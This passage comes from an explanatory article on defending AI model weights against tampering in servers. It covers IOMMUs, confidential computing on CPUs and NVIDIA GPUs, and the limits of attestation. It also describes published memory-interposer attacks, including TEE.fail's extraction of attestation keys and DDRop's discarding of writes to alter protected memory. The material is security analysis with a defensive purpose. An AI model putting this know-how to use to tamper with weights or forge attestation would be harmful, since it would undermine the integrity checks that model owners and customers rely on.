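An IOMMU is the most direct defense against a hostile DPU. The operating system keeps a table of the memory each device may use, and the IOMMU checks each request against that table. If a network card may use addresses 1,000 to 1,999 and the weights are at address 5,000, the IOMMU blocks the card's attempt to write there. NVIDIA's spokesperson probably had protections of this kind in mind.

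The IOMMU has to be on, and BIOS settings disable it by default, according to Schneier on Security. The operating system must also limit which addresses the card can use, because the IOMMU's table gives no protection if it allows all of them. The IOMMU also doesn't help against malware in the host's kernel, which controls the table and can write to memory without going through the IOMMU. GPUBreach got past an IOMMU by putting harmful data in memory that the GPU was allowed to use.

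Turning on the IOMMU might protect main memory from a hostile DPU but not the weights in a GPU's own memory, if the DPU can exchange data with the GPU directly. Two devices under the same switch in a server can do this unless the operator makes the switch send their traffic up to the IOMMU. Many AI servers use this direct route to move data quickly between network cards and GPUs.

A management controller can often change a server's firmware settings, so an attacker who has taken over one might switch off the IOMMU at the next restart. Measured boot may record the new setting, but the owner would notice the change only by checking that record.

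### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the machine's administrator. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program in the same way.

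Encryption alone would not keep the weights intact, because an attacker without the key could still overwrite the encrypted bytes. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights. Changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. About half of all random 16-bit floating-point values are at least 2 in size, infinite or NaN, so the chance that a scrambled block contains at least one such value is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%. Trained weights are mostly small fractions, so the attacker could wreck a model this way, but could not steer it towards a chosen answer without control over the scrambled values.

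TDX and SEV-SNP therefore also control who may write. The processor tracks which virtual machine owns each page and blocks writes from the host's software, other virtual machines and ordinary devices. A DPU can write only to pages that the protected virtual machine has deliberately shared, such as network buffers. If the model's files arrive through such a buffer, software in the protected machine must copy them into private memory before verifying their signature, or the DPU could change them after the check and before they are used.

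The GPU needs its own protection because the CPU doesn't control the GPU's memory. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to the memory that holds the customer's data, and the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them across the server. The H100 doesn't encrypt the weights in its own memory, so their safety there depends on the GPU's access controls and on how hard it is to reach the memory chips inside its package.

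If both halves had been switched on and working as designed, Eclypsium's attacker could not have changed the weights from the DPU. Malware in the host's operating system could not have changed them either, which makes this a stronger protection than the IOMMU. The attacker could still have stopped the server or refused to run the model.

Confidential computing doesn't protect the model from software inside the virtual machine. A malicious Python library that edits weights as they load would work just as well there as on an ordinary server, and encryption would hide the library from security tools on the host.

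### A report from the morning

A customer cannot see from a distance whether confidential computing is on. Attestation, a signed report by the hardware of what firmware and software it has loaded, is meant to settle this before the customer sends anything secret:

1. The customer sends the machine a random number, so that an attacker cannot answer with an old report.
2. The processor signs the number together with its recorded measurements, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU produces a similar report about its firmware and settings.
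3. The customer checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values.
4. If everything matches, the customer releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Because of the last step, an attacker who starts the machine with altered firmware never receives the weights in readable form unless they can forge the attestation report.

The measurements may cover less than the customer assumes. For a confidential virtual machine, they usually cover the virtual firmware and sometimes the kernel and its startup options. The serving program, its libraries and the model all load later. If nothing measures them, the report can be valid whichever model is loaded. Some designs let software inside the virtual machine add measurements, so an operator can include a hash of the weights just before loading them.

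NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. In the example above, the 9:02 report contains nothing about the change at 9:40. A second report at 9:45 would not include it either, because the hardware would sign the same stored measurements with a new random number instead of reading the memory again. Frequent reports can reveal a restart with different firmware, but they can reveal an altered weight only if some program has measured the weights again in the meantime.

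Attestation shows that the machine started in an approved state with memory isolation on, which the customer would otherwise have to take on the provider's word. Isolation then keeps outsiders from changing that state between attestation reports. Without it, a report would be little evidence of the machine's state a few hours later.

Running the weight checker inside a protected virtual machine makes repeated checks more trustworthy, because launch measurements can cover the checker and isolation can keep outsiders away from it. The checker can then hash the weights throughout the day and add each result to the record, so that a later report reflects the recent contents of memory. A flaw in the software inside the virtual machine would still let an attacker reach both the model and the checker.

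The Cloud Security Alliance describes a framework from MITRE, a US research organisation, that makes a similar division. Its first layer covers the hardware, the second the software that should have loaded, and the third whether the running system still matches what the owner verified. The Alliance mainly discusses the operating system's kernel, but a check on weights in memory would also belong in the third layer.

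### A circuit board between processor and memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | What the board does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | records encrypted data | reads some data protected by SGX |
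| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | makes two addresses lead to the same memory | reads and writes memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | records encrypted data | extracts keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | discards chosen writes | reads and changes memory protected by TDX |

WireTap worked because the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary to translate encrypted data back into the original values where only a few values were likely. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers then extended this line of work to recent server processors with DDR5. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts.

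SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. The attack only reads memory, so it cannot change weights itself, but an attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. A customer who accepted the false report would send the model to a machine where the attacker could edit it. The attack also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, because the customer relies on the processor's report to verify the part of the system that sends weights to the GPU.

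Battering RAM and DDRop can change what the processor reads. Both exploit a lack of freshness, which means the processor can decrypt what it finds in memory but cannot check whether it is the latest version. Suppose an address holds 5 and the processor writes 8. If the board discards the write, the processor later reads 5 and accepts it. Designs that cover large amounts of memory leave out freshness checks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM researchers believe a fix would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

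Intel and AMD check at startup for two addresses that lead to the same memory. Battering RAM passes this check because its board behaves normally at first and creates the overlap later. This is the same gap between verification and use that Eclypsium describes for models.

Old values are of limited use for changing a model's answers, because the attacker can only restore what was previously stored at the same address. DDRop uses old data to gain much wider access. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how the board discards the writes that should clear a new page table, which leaves entries prepared by the attacker in place. The attacker's own virtual machine can then read or change protected memory. The researchers also overwrote a virtual machine's launch measurement, which let a machine under the attacker's control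 pass verification as a trusted one. They showed some other results, including reading a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode.

All four attacks require physical access to the hardware. DDRop also requires control of the server's software, though its board costs less than $200 and takes only brief access to install. Eclypsium's attacker worked remotely, and would still have needed someone inside the data centre to get around confidential computing.

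Manufacturers do not promise to stop someone with physical access to the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of access, and says the attack leaves no trace. Customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, yet the provider's staff are among the few people who can open the server.

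A board of this kind does not fit between an H100 and its memory, because the memory chips are inside the same package as the GPU. But the weights still pass through main memory on their way to the GPU. In principle, an attacker who can change a protected virtual machine's memory could alter the weights before the virtual machine encrypts them. The GPU would then receive the altered weights even though the encrypted channel worked correctly.
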